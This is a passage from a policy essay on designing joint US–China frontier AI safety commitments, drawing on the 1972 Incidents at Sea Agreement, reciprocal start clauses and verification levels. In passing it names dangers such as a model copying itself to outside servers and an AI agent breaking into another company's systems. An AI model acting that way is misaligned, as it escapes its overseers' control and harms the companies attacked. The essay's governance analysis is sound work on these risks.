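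If each country tested its own firms' models, foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. Each model could also stay in its own country, which would avoid some of the licensing questions that China's draft export rules raise. But each side would rely on a tester that may be weak or lenient. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation and that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The two testers would also have to share test questions without letting developers see them, because developers could train their models to pass.

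### A neutral keeper with rotating hosts

Britain maintains the Seoul list, and CAICT runs the website for the Chinese pledge. For a joint text, a neutral body would instead publish the official wording, admit new signatories and receive their reports. The annual meeting would move between countries.

The 1972 *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* offers a model. Governments deposited it with the UN's maritime organisation, which sends them certified copies and tells them when a member gives notice to leave. The departure takes effect a year or more after the notice.

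Rotating the host gives each side a turn, although an American company might skip the meetings in Shanghai. A neutral keeper removes the objection that the host owns the commitment, but someone has to pay its staff, and both governments have to trust them. If the staff could only publish documents, the result might be little better than the British list.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the United States and China the first members of a governing council and supports each country's independent efforts to verify compliance. It favors a small number of parties because they could respond faster. Independent verification may suit two governments with intelligence services, but a developer such as MiniMax has no comparable means of checking on Google.

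### Drafting and signing without a loss of face

Some details of procedure would cost the signatories little and could be used with any of these designs.

The two sets of firms could draft the commitment together from the start. To answer China Daily's complaint about the September slowdown proposal, Chinese engineers would need to attend the first drafting meeting, not receive a finished text shortly before a summit. Joint drafting takes longer, and competitors that discuss release schedules may face competition-law problems.

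The commitment could have **equally authentic Chinese and English versions**, so that neither would be a translation with lower status. If the versions differed, however, there would be no original to settle the dispute. Drafters should therefore list the dangers they mean, such as help with making a pathogen or a model copying itself to outside servers, rather than rely on *anquan* or "safety".

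**Simultaneous signing.** If companies sign at the same time, neither side appears to follow the other. The organisers could list the companies alphabetically in each language version.

**A title that credits no country.** A title that described the duty, such as "Commitments on Testing Advanced AI Models", would avoid crediting the text to Seoul or Shanghai. Americans care about titles too. When the United States and China agreed in 1998 on regular talks about military safety at sea, the American delegation kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War connotations, according to Winkler's later article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

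**Thresholds based on capability.** The same threshold would apply to any model with a specified dangerous capability, whichever country it came from. Zeng and colleagues define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no fixed limit on training computation. But a developer may discover a dangerous capability only after training, whereas it can calculate computation in advance. A sensible compromise would be to use computation to decide when developers must test, and capability to decide when they must add safeguards or withhold a model.

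These details mostly affect loss of face. They would not persuade a company to accept a 90-day delay that it expected its competitors to ignore.

### A clause that starts and ends the duties together

A reciprocal start clause addresses that worry. Suppose twelve developers, six American and six Chinese, are considering a commitment to test new frontier models and withhold any that cross an agreed threshold. The duties would begin once four developers from each country had signed, and would lapse if either country had fewer than four signatories.

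By March, five American and three Chinese companies have signed, but none has any duties yet. The duties begin for all nine on the day in June when a fourth Chinese company signs. If two of the American companies leave the following year, only three American companies remain and the duties end for everyone. A company can therefore sign early without restraining itself before its competitors do, which lowers the expected loss in the decision rule. Early signatures also mean less, because a company could sign for the publicity and hope that the duties never begin.

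The commitment is fragile when it has only the minimum number of signatories. Assume that each signatory has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year and decides independently. The chance that the duties survive the year would then be:

| Signatories from each country | One side keeps at least four | Both sides keep at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 66% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

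Recruiting a fifth signatory on each side would stabilize the commitment more than recruiting a sixth. The real figures would probably be worse, because companies linked by shareholdings would not decide independently and either government could press all its companies to leave on the same day.

#### If a large developer never signs

The clause takes effect based on the number of companies that sign, regardless of their size. Suppose the six American developers hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the group's computing power, and the four smallest sign. The duties would begin with only 40% of that computing power covered. Chinese signatories would have to withhold a dangerous model while the largest American developer remained free to release one.

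The drafters could add a rule that the duties start only once signatories hold at least 70% of the computing power on each side. But the other five American companies hold only 60%, so the largest could block the duties by refusing to sign. The nuclear test ban treaty has the same problem because China and others insisted on a similar condition, and thirty years later it still has not entered into force.

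The duties could take effect at different times. Testing and incident reporting could start once four firms on each side had signed, and withholding could start only once the developer of each country's most capable model had joined. A large company that stayed out could then block only withholding, the most important duty.

#### If a signatory files false reports

Suppose the commitment has exactly four signatories on each side and one Chinese company hides a failed test. The Chinese side still counts as four, so the other seven companies keep carrying the burden of their duties. If they expose and expel the company, the Chinese side falls to three and all the duties lapse, so they have a reason to ignore the evidence.

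A signatory that regretted joining could also falsely accuse a competitor to end the commitment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agreements whose restrictions relax when AI incidents become rare, because someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. The parties may have an interest in manipulating whatever a clause counts.

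One remedy is to let the neutral keeper remove a company only when evaluators from both countries agree that it cheated. The affected side could then have 90 days to find a replacement before the duties lapsed. This protects companies against false accusations, but a country's evaluators could also block the removal of their own company by refusing to agree.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The precedent that came up in Shanghai, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, shows how rivals can keep a modest commitment for a long time. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes collided, and aircraft made low passes over the other side's ships. Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that a Soviet bomber crashed while passing close to an American aircraft carrier in May 1968, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks that March. The Soviet Union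 accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed the agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, its main requirements were:

- Ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use recognised signals when manoeuvring near each other.
- Ships carrying out surveillance had to keep a safe distance from the ships they were watching.
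- Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots had to take care near the other side's ships and aircraft and could not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés in the two capitals would exchange information about incidents, and delegations would meet every year.

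A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on non-military ships. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, so it was much closer to an incident-reporting scheme than to a slowdown.

According to Moss, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Union wanted fixed limits on how close ships and aircraft could come, while the United States wanted general rules of conduct. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that it could return to the question, which remained unsettled 45 years later. AI negotiators could similarly agree on how to report dangerous behaviour before they agree on an exact threshold. The drawback is continuing argument about borderline cases, such as the low passes that Russian jets made over an American destroyer in 2016.

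#### How the yearly reviews worked

When one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it documented the incident and could complain through its attaché. Delegations then discussed the serious cases at the annual review, which alternated between the two capitals and stayed out of the press. According to Winkler's article for the Naval Institute, a Soviet admiral admitted at a review in the mid-1980s that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and said the pilot would be punished.

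The reviews continued through serious political crises. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS Harlan County. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that American officials considered delaying the Moscow meeting or moving it to neutral Vienna. A legal adviser objected that the Soviet Union could call a delay a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish social events. In 1985, after one of their officers was killed in East Germany, the Americans postponed the review by six months. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records that the American and Russian navies were still holding the consultations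 in July 2019.

#### Why both navies kept to it

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The agreement may not explain the whole drop, since relations between the two governments were also improving. But complaints did lead to changes. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, the harassment stopped. The Americans also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained.

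Both sides had something to lose from a collision, and either could retaliate if harassed. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) also credits the use of naval officers, rather than career diplomats, to run the agreement. The officers understood the manoeuvres they were discussing and could correct their own crews. The closest equivalent in AI would be the engineers who run evaluations and respond to incidents, rather than the policy staff who usually attend summits.

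Pedrozo writes that the agreement also raised the Soviet Navy's prestige and gave it a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Red Army lacked. This suggests that recognition as an equal can be part of the reward for signing. It is hard to say how much recognition mattered, because the Soviet Navy also benefited from fewer collisions.

Later agreements between the United States and China borrowed many of the same provisions but have held less well. Winkler's Naval Institute article offers several explanations. The two governments disagree about which rights a coastal state has in the waters where their ships meet. Disputes now often reach the public through social media, which makes admitting a fault more embarrassing. The defence ministries signed the agreements on their own behalf, and China's leaders have sometimes told their ministry to break off contact. AI negotiators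 would face a hard choice about publicity, because private reviews make it easier for a company to admit a fault but prevent customers and researchers from learning about it.

Routine meetings may be more useful than an emergency telephone line. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) notes that China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after the 1999 bombing of its Belgrade embassy or the 2001 collision between military aircraft near Hainan. It recommends a narrow, voluntary channel that technical staff use regularly. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing dialogue based on the 1998 maritime talks, with industry representatives in its subgroups. That would at least give developers a place to discuss incidents with foreign competitors.

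### Where the naval comparison fails

The naval agreement bound two organisations with chains of command, so a Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot. An official at the US Commerce Department cannot discipline an OpenAI engineer. Pedrozo points out that the agreement covered only military forces, and that fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian agencies carried out most of the Chinese harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009. A Chinese or American government could likewise keep its own promise while a company outside the agreement carried on as before. Start-ups, foreign subsidiaries and people who modify open models would be especially hard to cover.

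Unlike navies, companies also have commercial reasons to break a promise, because a developer that withholds a model could lose many customers.

The biggest difference is how visible violations are. When a Soviet destroyer crossed an American ship's bow, both crews could see and photograph it, so the victim of a violation was usually also a witness. A developer that skips a safety test or trains a second version of a model may leave no trace that competitors can see. The naval model therefore fits conduct that crosses a boundary, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, because the company under attack would have its own records, as Hugging Face did. For promises about training and internal testing, signatories would have to accept inspections that were unnecessary under the naval agreement.

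### Objections to moving the forum

Offering several texts or venues could encourage forum shopping, in which developers choose the weakest. With parallel texts, the working group could reduce this risk by setting minimum duties and recognising only texts that included all of them. If the minimum included a threshold for withholding a model, the current Chinese pledge would fail, and its 22 signatories would have to accept a stronger version to qualify. Without thresholds, more firms would qualify, but the commitment would protect people less from the most dangerous models. Drafters would face this choice in any forum.

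A Chinese host might also gain international standing for its controls on political content. Pedrozo made a similar objection to a naval agreement with China, arguing that the prestige could help the Chinese navy obtain a larger share of the defence budget. The drafters could exclude political speech from the list of dangers and state that recognising a test does not endorse the host's other rules. That would limit the legal effect, but the host would still get the publicity. Graylin thinks sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences, because an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on the present situation and creates a new way to verify what the other side does. His argument is stronger for a shared incident vocabulary than for a ceremony with no duties, which would bring the host prestige without giving outsiders anything to verify.

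Western firms may refuse to sign in Shanghai. Researchers from Western companies have signed expert statements there, but no leading Western developer is known to have signed a safety commitment there as a company. Signing the same text in a second city would save American executives the trip, but they would still face criticism for sharing a document with Chinese competitors. Parallel texts would reduce that criticism, since an American company would sign only an American document. The White House Accord could serve as one of the two texts, but only if Washington allowed the comparison with a Chinese one, and it has shown little interest in international AI rules.

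The last objection is that outsiders could not independently check promises made in Shanghai. The Seoul text has the same weakness. How much outsiders can check depends partly on the promise, and Zeng and colleagues distinguish three levels of verification:

1. **Reviewing documents.** Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, wherever it signed.
2. **Testing behaviour.** Outsiders can test any model they can download or query. This may be easier for Chinese developers that release their models openly than for American developers that keep theirs closed.
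3. **Technical verification.** This includes chips that produce a tamper-resistant record of the work they have done, and audits that confirm facts about a model without revealing it. Zeng and colleagues describe this as something to explore, not as a ready method.

A first joint text could cover published frameworks, tests of released models and incidents that affect other companies. Promises about secret training runs would have to wait until outsiders could check them, either through access to the developer's systems or with a reliable technical method. Neither a Chinese nor a neutral host could provide that access without the consent of the company and its government.
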